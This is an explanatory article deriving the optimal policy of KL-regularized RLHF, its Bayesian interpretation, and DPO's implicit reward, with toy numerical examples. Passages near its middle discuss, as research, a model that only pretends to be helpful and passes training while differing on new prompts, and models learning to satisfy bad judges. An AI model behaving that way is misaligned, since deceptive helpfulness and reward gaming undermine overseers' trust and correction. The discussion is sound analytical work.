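# Implicit rewards as scaled log-probability ratios in KL-regularized fine-tuning and DPO

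## Fine-tuning with a reward and a penalty for drifting

Companies that build chatbots start with a language model trained to predict text, then train it further, or *fine-tune* it, so that its answers suit its users. One common method gives the model a reward for each response and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a fixed copy of itself, the *reference model*. The best possible result of this training has an exact formula. The formula can also be inverted to compute a score for every response from the tuned model, the reference model and a constant, β. This score is called the *implicit reward*. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method from 2023, relies on the same formula.

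### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A program draws one token, appends it, and repeats until it draws the token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a language model as defining a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Fixing the beginning of the sequence as a prompt x gives a distribution over responses y, written π(y|x).

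That distribution covers too many responses to list. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and in some of their tasks the model wrote 24-token continuations, of which about 10¹¹³ are possible. But it is easy to draw samples and to compute the exact probability of any one response.

Multiplying hundreds of small numbers is awkward, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36, and its log-probability is −0.11 − 0.69 − 0.22 = −1.02. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and a difference of one nat is a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability. A response with probability 0.1 has a log-probability of −2.30 nats. A hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each total −69 nats, which is easier to work with than 8 × 10⁻³¹.

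Suppose a model can answer "Why is the sky blue?" in only three ways: A, a one-line answer; B, a short explanation; and C, a short explanation with an everyday example. Before fine-tuning, the model gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1.

### From human comparisons to a reward

The best-known way to get a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three-step process OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which became the standard recipe for RLHF.

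Ouyang and colleagues began with GPT-3, a model that only continues text. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such a model may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. So Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting *supervised* model answers questions, and usually serves as the reference model in later fine-tuning.

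Next they had people rank several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and fitted a *reward model* to the rankings. A reward model is typically a copy of the language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and a response. In the last step, the supervised model generated responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them without human review, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to score higher. In later comparisons, people preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

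Ziegler and colleagues asked people for rankings because, in early experiments, people could not give consistent fine-grained scores. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers themselves picked from four summaries or four pieces of cheerful prose, they chose the same one only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The usual tool for turning such choices into numbers is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that each response to a prompt has a hidden score r(x,y), and that people choose between two responses with probability

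P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Give the toy responses A, B and C the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Then people prefer C to B 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by e.

Training fits the reward model r to pairs of responses in which a person preferred y_w to y_l, by minimizing −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). The loss is 0.13 when the model scores y_w two points above y_l and 2.13 when it scores y_w two points below, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

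The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so rewards of 100, 101 and 102 predict the same choices as 0, 1 and 2. No number of comparisons between responses to one prompt can determine the constant added to all their rewards. This will matter later. The formula is also a fairly strong assumption about people, because it can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

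### The objective, and what the penalty costs

A reward model is only an estimate, and an optimizer pushed hard enough will find responses that score well for bad reasons. So the last stage of training does not maximize reward alone. For each prompt it maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over the responses that the tuned model π itself produces, and π_ref is the reference model. The second term contains the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

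KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

The quantity inside the brackets is the *log ratio* of a response. It is positive if fine-tuning has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the tuned model's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The *KL coefficient* β is the amount of reward the objective subtracts for each nat of divergence.

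In the toy case, suppose that training moves the model from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4).

| Response | Reward | π_ref | π | Log ratio (nats) | π × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one line | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.69 | −0.21 |
| B, explanation | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C, explanation with example | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.39 | 0.55 |

The last column adds up to a KL divergence of 0.35 nats, and the average reward has risen from 0.5 to 1.1. With β = 1 the objective is 1.1 − 0.35 = 0.75, up from 0.5 for the original model. Always giving C gets the top reward of 2, but its KL divergence is log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats, so the objective falls to −0.30, worse than leaving the model alone. With β = 0.1 the penalty for always giving C is only 0.23, and the objective is 1.77, compared with 1.07 for the mixed distribution.

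The penalty is large when the tuned model often produces responses that the reference model rarely produces, but small when it merely stops producing a response that was already rare. If the tuned model drops C and splits C's probability between A and B in their old proportions, the divergence is just 0.11 nats. In general, if the tuned model produces only responses from a set that has total probability p under the reference model, and keeps their relative proportions, the divergence is log(1/p) nats. If the tuned model gives any probability to a response that has probability zero under the reference model, the divergence is infinite.

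Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to continue stories in a vividly descriptive style and another to continue them happily, targeting divergences of 6 and 10 nats. By this rule, 6 nats is enough to restrict the model to continuations that the reference model writes about once in 400 tries, and 10 nats to those it writes about once in 22,000. They adjusted β during training to reach these targets, because runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For summaries they fixed β instead, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They had rescaled the reward to have variance 1 on the reference model's samples, so the penalty per nat was at most a tenth of a standard deviation of reward.

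In practice, the training program estimates the KL divergence from samples instead of summing over all responses. It draws responses from the tuned model, sums each response's token log-probabilities under both models, subtracts the reference model's total from the tuned model's, and averages the differences. The penalty therefore adjusts each response's reward to r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

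That correction has two parts. The first, β log π_ref(y|x), penalizes responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. The second, −β log π(y|x), penalizes the tuned model for concentrating on a few responses. Averaged over samples, it is β times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Without the entropy part, the three responses in the toy case with β = 1 are worth −0.51, −0.20 and −0.30, so the best model would always give B. Adding the entropy part back makes the best model mix all three.

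Researchers have given several reasons for the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues expected their sentiment model to write incoherent text without it. They asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so it was part of the specification for those style tasks. They also pointed out that it keeps the tuned model's text close to the kind the reward model had learned to score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that the penalty preserves variety and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

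### Where the objective came from

The objective comes from *KL-control*, a branch of control theory in which a controller is penalized for deviating from a default behavior. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that had already learned to generate sequences, in their case melodies and text strings that encode molecules. They kept a frozen copy of the trained network and maximized reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the copy. Multiplying by c gives the objective above, with c in the place of β. They combined a reward with a trained network because the rules of music theory do not capture what makes a tune good, and a network trained only on existing tunes tends to wander. They also tried the objective without its entropy term, and noted that the optimal policy then always picks a single next note.

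Ziegler and colleagues then applied the penalty to language models, with a reward learned from people. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty against a reference model, although training now has many more stages than InstructGPT's three, and the reference model may be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can fit the Bradley–Terry model to human preferences directly through the probabilities of the tuned and reference models, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) catalogs the many variants that followed.

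Whichever way a developer trains the model, its behavior reflects both the reward and the reference model, and the behavior alone does not show what each contributed. After reinforcement learning with 60,000 human labels, the summarizers of Ziegler and colleagues copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The researchers had not asked for copying, but they had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy, and the untuned model already copied occasionally, which kept those summaries accurate. The reward strengthened a behavior that the reference model already had. When the researchers started from a model that had first learned to imitate human-written summaries, the copying rates fell to 6% and 30%. The starting point may not explain the whole drop, because people labeled each model's own output as it trained, so the reward changed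 too. Still, a description of the reward alone would not have predicted either model's behavior.

What does a model tuned this way in effect optimize, and how much of that comes from each of the reward, the reference model and β?

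## The best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward

For each prompt, the KL-regularized objective has a single best distribution over responses, which we can find with a few lines of algebra. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the tuned model, and its one action is to write a response.

Fix a prompt and leave x out of the notation. Written as a sum over all responses, the objective is

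J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The reward r(y) is the same number as β log exp(r(y)/β), because the logarithm undoes the exponential. After that substitution both sums contain β and a logarithm, and they merge into one:

J(π) = β Σ π(y) log[π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)].

The numerator gives each response a positive weight: its probability under the reference model, multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β. These weights do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, the *partition function* Z, turns them into probabilities:

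Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)  and  π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The distribution π* is the *target distribution*. Now replace the numerator with Z π*(y). The probabilities π(y) add up to one, so log Z comes out of the sum, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z does not depend on the tuned model, so training can only change the divergence. This divergence is from the target distribution, whereas the penalty in the original objective is a divergence from the reference model. And a KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number z, log z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1, so

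−KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ π(y) log[π*(y)/π(y)] ≤ Σ π*(y) − Σ π(y) = 0,

with equality only if the two distributions agree on every response. The highest possible value of the objective is therefore β log Z, and only π* reaches it.

Fan (2026) derives the same optimal policy in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* by setting the derivative for each response to zero. At the optimum, the adjusted reward r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals β log Z for every response. If one response had a higher adjusted reward than another, shifting a little probability from the other response to it would raise the objective. The shift would also raise its log ratio and so lower its adjusted reward, until the gap closed.

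Fan's conditions are that the coefficient β is above zero, the rewards have an upper limit so that Z is finite, and the reference model gives some probability to every output the tuned model can produce. Language models meet the last condition almost automatically, since they give every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero.

### Three responses at β = 1

From here on, the reference model in the example of the three answers about the blue sky favors the one-line answer more heavily, with probabilities of 0.70 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.05 for C. The rewards are still 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1.

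| Response | Reward | π_ref | exp(r/β) | Weight | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one line | 0 | 0.70 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| B, explanation | 1 | 0.25 | 2.718 | 0.680 | 0.389 |
| C, explanation with example | 2 | 0.05 | 7.389 | 0.369 | 0.211 |

The weights add up to Z = 1.749, and dividing by Z gives the last column. C has become about four times as likely, but A is still the most likely response despite having the lowest reward. A started out 14 times as likely as C, and a two-point advantage in reward multiplies C's odds relative to A by only 7.4. To be as likely as A, C would need a reward ln 14 ≈ 2.64 points above A's.

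The average reward rises from 0.35 under the reference model to 0.81 under the target. The divergence from the reference model is 0.25 nats, so the objective is 0.56, which is log 1.749, matching the derivation. Adding 100 to every reward would multiply every weight by the same factor, so the target would not change.

The formula for π* is exact, and with three responses the probabilities are easy to calculate. With 10¹¹³ responses, nobody can compute Z, which those probabilities depend on, so developers have to approximate π* by training.

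### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule starts with a *prior*, a distribution over the possibilities before seeing some evidence. It multiplies each possibility's prior probability by its *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, and rescales the products to get the *posterior*. In their reading, the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward and takes the place of the likelihood, and π* is the posterior.

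We can sample from π* by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each one with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward any response can get. In the example, this filter keeps 13.5% of A's, 36.8% of B's and every C. Out of 1,000 draws, there are about 700 A's, 250 B's and 50 C's, of which about 95, 92 and 50 pass. Those are 40%, 39% and 21% of the responses that pass, which matches π*. In terms of Bayes' rule, the evidence is that a response passed the filter, and the posterior is the distribution of responses that passed.

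The filter also explains why Korbak and colleagues call the objective an *evidence lower bound*. After subtracting r_max, the rewards are −2, −1 and 0, and Z is 0.237, the chance that a random draw gets through. Statisticians call its logarithm, −1.44, the log evidence. Dividing the identity above by β gives J(π)/β = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*), so the objective, measured in nats, can never exceed the log evidence. The untouched reference model scores −1.65, and the target distribution reaches the log evidence. Statisticians often can't compute a posterior directly, so they pick a family of manageable distributions and raise the lower bound as far as the family allows. This is called *variational inference*. On this account, fine-tuning with a KL penalty is variational inference over all the distributions that the network's weights can produce.

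Korbak and colleagues value the comparison most for separating the choice of a target from its approximation. For example, someone who wants a chatbot that never curses can multiply the reference model's probabilities by 0 for responses with a curse word and by 1 for all others, then rescale, without inventing a reward. If the rule in the toy example forbade one-line answers, B would get 0.83 and C 0.17, and B would still be five times as likely as C.

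Several methods can approximate the target. Reinforcement learning changes the network's weights so that it samples responses from approximately the right distribution. Filtering leaves the weights unchanged but requires more sampling at the time of use, about four draws for each surviving response in the example. Fan analyzes another method, which draws responses from the reference model and trains the network to imitate them, weighting each one by exp(r/β). This minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(π* ‖ π), but a network flexible enough to match the target exactly would still end at π*. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, this method did about as well as standard ones on equal budgets. Methods that used reward signals of the same granularity made nearly identical updates when the samples covered the target well, but their updates differed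 more when coverage got worse.

Separating the target policy from the training helps diagnose problems. If a developer trains with β = 1 and the model always gives C, training has failed to reach the target. If the model gives A 40% of the time, as the target specifies, and the developer is unhappy with that, more training won't help because the target itself is wrong.

### How literally to take the evidence

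Korbak and colleagues trace their view to *control as inference*, a framework they credit to Levine (2018). It treats decision-making as inference in a probabilistic model of an agent, its preferences and its environment. Roughly, one assumes that the probability of an agent behaving optimally rises with the exponential of the reward, then infers what the agent did given that it behaved optimally.

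Conditioning on a good outcome can favor the wrong action when luck is involved. In *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a page that collects Korbak's forum comments, Korbak notes that Levine's basic derivation has an optimism bias, because the agent in effect assumes that its surroundings will behave favorably, however unlikely that is. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 10 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is 0.1. But the average of exp(reward) is 221 for the gamble and 2.7 for the certain reward, so with β = 1 and equal priors, conditioning on a good outcome favors the gamble by 81 to 1. Korbak adds that the rest of Levine's paper deals with this problem.

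The KL-regularized objective avoids this flaw because it averages the reward before exponentiating. It would weight the gamble by exp(0.1) ≈ 1.1 and the certain reward by 2.7. When a fixed reward model scores a finished response, the reward isn't random, so both calculations give the same result. They can differ if the response is a search query or a move in a conversation, because what happens next is partly chance.

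In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu identify a different shortcoming in the general framework, which is that it neglects what an agent can learn from its actions. An agent that doesn't yet know how its environment works has to balance exploring against using what it knows. This doesn't affect the formula for π*, which takes the reward as given, but it matters for a training run, which can only reinforce good responses that it happens to sample.

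The Bayesian reading fits the likelihood less well. In ordinary statistics, a likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose. Here the developer sets the weight exp(r/β) by choosing a reward scale and a β, and nobody observed a filter keeping 36.8% of B's. Korbak and colleagues describe exponentiating the reward as the standard approach among several. Halving β adds no evidence, but it squares every weight, which has the same effect as seeing all the evidence twice.

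For this reason Fan calls π* a *Gibbs posterior*, or a generalized Bayes update, and calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. The name Gibbs comes from physics, where the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. The algebra is the same as for an ordinary Bayesian posterior, but the generalized term doesn't imply that π* is what a rational observer would have to believe after seeing some data.

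If the Bradley–Terry model holds and β is 1, the ratio of two responses' weights equals the odds that a person prefers one to the other. People choose C over A 88% of the time, which is odds of 7.4 to 1, so the target multiplies the reference model's odds of C against A by 7.4. Preference data can supply that number, but they can't show that the policy should multiply the odds by it.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, suggest a way to make exp(r/β) an actual likelihood. People estimate the probability that a response has some yes-or-no property, and the logarithm of that probability is the reward, though few reward models work this way. If raters judge that a child would understand A with probability 0.2, B with 0.5 and C with 0.9, the rewards are log 0.2, log 0.5 and log 0.9. With β = 1, exp(r/β) is then the raters' estimate, and the target probabilities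 are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. If the raters are right, this is the reference model's distribution of answers given that the child understood.

### What happens without the penalty

At β = 0 the derivation fails because it divides by β. The objective is then the average reward, so the best policy in the example always gives C. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is equally good, and every other response gets probability zero.

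Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and argue that the objective causes it. Better exploration would not prevent it, because even if training covered every possible response, the best policy would still put all its probability on the one with the highest reward. A perfect reward would not prevent it either. They write that even if C really is the best answer, we would not want a model that only gives C. They add that researchers have seen models lose fluency and variety after training on reward alone, in tasks including translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

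That evidence is weaker than the argument it accompanies. A reward that captured what people want would be low for repetitive, broken text, so a loss of fluency suggests that the reward was wrong, which is the problem that Korbak and colleagues set aside. Their case depends on variety being worth having even when the reward is right. They concede in a footnote that for a translation or a summary one might care only about the single best output, and they give two replies. The first is that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is. The second is that the single most probable output is often poor, while methods that use many samples, such as taking a vote among several attempts at a problem, do better. But a person who wants to maximize reward would choose the response with the highest reward, which may not be the most probable one.

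They also cite the success of methods that train toward a target distribution without reinforcement learning. Generative distributional control, for example, gets comparable results, though it isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning because it minimizes a divergence averaged over the target's responses instead of the model's own. They conclude that the divergence must be the part that matters, since maximizing reward without one leads to degenerate text and minimizing one works without reinforcement learning.

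More recent practice has weakened the first half of that argument. *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, shows a run in which developers trained an open model, OLMo-2-7B, directly from its base version with β = 0. The reward came from a program that checked the answers. Over about a million attempts, the reward climbed while the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, a shape the lecture calls healthy. These curves can't show how varied the model's answers remained, but variety matters least on tasks with checkable answers.

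### A principle or a training aid?

After Korbak published the argument online, other researchers disputed whether the penalty is justified by anything beyond its usefulness in training. One critic, whom Korbak quotes in reply, said that staying close to the original distribution "feels like more of a hack". The critic argued that the optimal action is not random, so a model should usually give the output that looks best given what it knows. If somebody wants ten different attempts at a problem, they can design the reward to encourage variety, for example by rewarding each attempt for succeeding where the earlier ones failed. The critic saw no particular reason why resembling web text should produce the right kind of variety, but would keep the penalty for practical reasons, because it keeps the model exploring and slows its drift enough for the reward model to keep up.

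Another reader compared forecasting the weather with finding the shortest path through a maze. A forecaster should give a spread of probabilities because nobody can know the answer, but a maze solver should give the shortest path, which is better than a distribution over the ten shortest.

Another objection was that the KL penalty may be unnecessary even as an aid. When training changes the model only a little, any method that raises reward while limiting the change should work, and PPO already limits how far the model moves at each step. Korbak answered that such limits, and early stopping, are implicit KL penalties and can still be seen as updates to a prior. That seems broadly right, but the exact formula holds only for the explicit penalty. Even with a limit on each step, many small steps can take the model far from the reference model.

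On the other side, one researcher wrote that it was very important for fine-tuning to produce a conditional version of the original model, meaning the original distribution restricted or reweighted by some condition. The researcher doubted that feedback would be reliable. Unless people will eventually be able to judge hard things, such as whether a complex claim is true, optimizing their judgment requires some protection against a model that learns to satisfy bad judges, and staying close to existing text is one. Korbak made the related point that human-written text already carries much human knowledge, reasoning and perhaps values, so adjusting that distribution may be easier than specifying good behavior from scratch. The reward model then only has to be accurate on familiar kinds of text.

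Korbak thought the disagreement was mostly a philosophical one about whether one wants a decision-maker that acts in the world or a model of a probability distribution over texts. Korbak acknowledged that for a decision-maker, staying close to the original distribution may be only a means to an end.

In the toy example, the 0.70 that the reference model gives to A measures how often it writes one-line answers, not how good they are. If the rewards are right, staying close to the reference model lowers the average reward by 1.19 points, from 2 for always giving C to the target's 0.81, and adds only variety. If the rewards are unreliable, the 0.70 may be informative, because people's writing habits reflect some of what the raters missed. So the case for the penalty as a principle depends on how much one trusts the reward and on where the reference model's habits came from. In the standard recipe,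 the reference model has already been trained on answers written by hired contractors, so it is a much narrower prior than human writing in general.

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that RLHF yields a conditional model, as opposed to something like an agent with goals. They think the result of Korbak and colleagues would support the hypothesis if it held in practice. But they point out that even when a researcher wants a conditional model, the feedback may not determine which condition the model ends up with. If the reward is 1 when a cat is in a camera's view and 0 otherwise, the condition is clear. A model trained for helpfulness, however, could behave as if conditioned on "this is a very helpful AI", on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", or only on the text being helpful, and all of these fit high scores. Similarly, rewarding images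 that people find beautiful could condition the model on a more beautiful world, on a world that suits the raters' tastes, or on a person who wants the raters' approval.

This is consistent with the proof that the optimum is unique, which concerns one prompt and a reward defined for every response to it. In that setting, the reweighted distribution is the only optimum, however one interprets the condition behind it. A training run scores a limited number of responses to a limited number of prompts, and the network's behavior everywhere else depends on how it generalizes. A helpful assistant and an assistant pretending to be helpful may write the same answers to all 31,000 prompts in a training set but differ on the next one.

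## Reading a reward off two models

The formula for the target distribution turns a reward into a model. It involves only a multiplication and a division, so we can also run it backwards and turn a model into a reward. Start from

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Divide both sides by π_ref(y|x), take logarithms, multiply by β, and move Z(x) to the other side:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

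The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which anyone with both models can compute. The second term is infeasible to compute, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt.

In the example of the blue sky, β is 1 and log Z is 0.559.

| Response | π_ref | π* | Log ratio | Log ratio + log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one line | 0.70 | 0.400 | −0.559 | 0 |
| B, explanation | 0.25 | 0.389 | 0.441 | 1 |
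| C, explanation with example | 0.05 | 0.211 | 1.441 | 2 |

The last column contains the original rewards. Someone who has only the two models gets the log ratios instead. The gaps between the log ratios match the gaps between the rewards, with C one point above B and B one point above A, but every value is 0.559 too low.

### From the inversion to the DPO loss

The missing constant doesn't affect predictions about which response people will choose. By the inverted formula, exp(r(x,y)) equals (π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β multiplied by Z(x)^β. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the factor Z(x)^β appears in the numerator and in both terms of the denominator, so it cancels:

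P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]).

For C against A, this is σ(1.441 + 0.559) = σ(2) = 0.88, the same answer as the original rewards give.

Rafailov and colleagues turned this identity into a training method. They put the model in training, π, in the place of π*, and adjust it until the formula predicts people's choices as well as possible. For pairs in which a person preferred y_w to y_l, the DPO loss is the average of

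−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the score from a separate network. Minimizing it fits a reward to the comparisons, and π is already the optimal model for that reward, so reinforcement learning isn't needed afterwards. The loss for each pair requires four log-probabilities, two of them from the frozen reference model.

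Ideally, the reference model is the one that wrote the responses people compared. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute. For a data set of 170,000 dialogues whose responses came from an unknown model, they trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, to imitate the preferred responses and used the result as the reference model. In another experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time.

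The same cancellation works for rankings. In the *Plackett–Luce model*, a person picks the best response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and Z drops out of each pick. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026) applies this model to computer programs that have to pass several tests. One program beats another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. If neither beats the other, the pair has no winner. If the tests establish only that the first of three programs beats the third, three complete rankings are possible, and their probabilities add up to the Bradley–Terry probability for that pair.

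The inversion also works outside text, as long as the probabilities can be computed. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes its use with models that generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Finding the probability of a finished image takes a great deal of computation, so DPO for these models defines the implicit reward over the whole sequence of steps and then minimizes an approximation to the loss that is easier to compute.

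### What a training step does

The *gradient* of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the network's weights raises the loss fastest, and training steps in the opposite direction. Write r̂(x,y) for the implicit reward of the model at its current stage of training. Each pair contributes this to the gradient of the DPO loss:

−β · σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

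The two terms in the brackets set the direction of each training step, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference model has no term in the brackets because its weights never change.

The factor σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) weights each pair's gradient. It is the Bradley–Terry probability, under the current implicit rewards, that a person would choose the rejected response. The factor is close to zero when the implicit reward favors the preferred response by a wide margin, so the pair has little effect, and close to one when it favors the rejected response by a wide margin. The coefficient β scales the whole gradient and also converts log ratios into rewards inside the factor.

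Training usually starts with π as a copy of the reference model, so all log ratios are zero and every pair gets a factor of 0.5. Once training reaches the target distribution in the example, the 88% of comparisons in which people choose C over A each push C up against A with a factor of σ(−2) = 0.12. The other 12% push the opposite way with a factor of 0.88. Both pushes have a total size of 0.88 × 0.12, so they cancel and training stops.

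This balance depends on many judgments of the same pair. Preference data sets often have only one comparison per prompt, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. For a single comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so any balance has to come from similar prompts where people chose differently, or from stopping training early.

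Rafailov and colleagues also tested a method without the changing factor, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely. When asked to summarize a Reddit post about a relationship, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, regroups the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss so that the difference in implicit rewards is β times the change in the log odds of y_w against y_l from the reference model to the tuned model. The loss can therefore be low even if the tuned model still gives the rejected response more often. In the example, A is still 1.9 times as likely as C under the target, but C's odds against A have increased by the factor of 7.4 that the preferences imply.

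In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider this a flaw. The log ratios are zero whenever the two models agree, whatever people prefer, so the loss pushes the tuned model away from the reference model even on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. Suppose the ideal probabilities are proportional to exp(r) and the reference model already has them: 0.090 for A, 0.245 for B and 0.665 for C. People still choose C over A 88% of the time, so DPO with β = 1 moves the model to 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867. Hu and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that no loss in a broad family that includes DPO can improve a model on prompts where it does poorly without also changing it on prompts where it already does well.

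Their description of the behavior is right, but the behavior doesn't come from DPO's change of variables. Optimizing the KL-regularized objective multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) however good those probabilities already are, so perfect reinforcement learning would move the model just as far. The implicit reward measures only the change from the reference model, not how good the reference model was to begin with.

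### The one reward that the log ratio can represent

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if, for each prompt, they differ only by a constant, which may vary from prompt to prompt. For three responses to one prompt, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 are equivalent to 100, 101 and 102, but not to 0, 2 and 4. Their Lemma 1 states that equivalent rewards predict the same choices under the Bradley–Terry model and the same rankings under Plackett–Luce. Lemma 2 states that equivalent rewards have the same optimal model under the KL-regularized objective.

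Using β log(π/π_ref) as the reward might seem to restrict which preferences DPO can learn, since the probabilities in π have to add up to one. Theorem 1 rules this out. If β is above zero and the reference model gives every response some probability, then every class contains a reward of this form for some distribution π. The theorem covers all distributions, including those that a given network is too small to represent. A further proof shows that each class contains exactly one such reward, the one that satisfies

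Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) = 1.

The left side is the partition function, so the condition is Z(x) = 1. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any member of the class gives the reward that satisfies it. From 0, 1 and 2 we subtract 0.559, and from 100, 101 and 102 we subtract 100.559. Both give −0.559, 0.441 and 1.441, and the sum is then 0.70 × 0.572 + 0.25 × 1.554 + 0.05 × 4.225 = 1. Adding a nonzero constant c to this reward would multiply the sum by exp(c/β), so no other member of the class satisfies the condition.

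Under this condition, an implicit reward of zero means that fine-tuning left a response's probability unchanged, not that the response is of average quality. The average implicit reward is at most zero over the reference model's responses and at least zero over the tuned model's. In the example, the two averages are −0.21 and 0.25, and the second is β times the KL divergence.

The condition also caps the implicit reward at β log(1/π_ref), because no probability can exceed one. With β = 1, the cap is 0.36 for A and 3.00 for C. If people strongly preferred one-line answers, the implicit reward could represent this only by giving B and C very negative values.

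When developers train a separate reward model and then use PPO, nothing forces Z(x) to equal 1. The constant doesn't change the optimum, but Rafailov and colleagues explain that leaving it in the rewards can make the updates noisy. Developers have therefore trained another network to estimate it or subtracted the score of a human-written response as a rough substitute, but DPO needs neither step.

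### The constant for each prompt

Suppose we have both models but no record of how the developer trained the tuned one. We then can't determine several things from the log ratios, starting with the constant for each prompt.

A second prompt, "Why do leaves turn red?", has the same kinds of answer and the same rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but the reference model already assigns higher probability to the better answers, with 0.05 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.70 for C. Here log Z is 1.775, so the implicit rewards are −1.775, −0.775 and 0.225. The best answer about leaves has an implicit reward of 0.225, below the 0.441 of the middling answer about the sky, even though its actual reward is one point higher.

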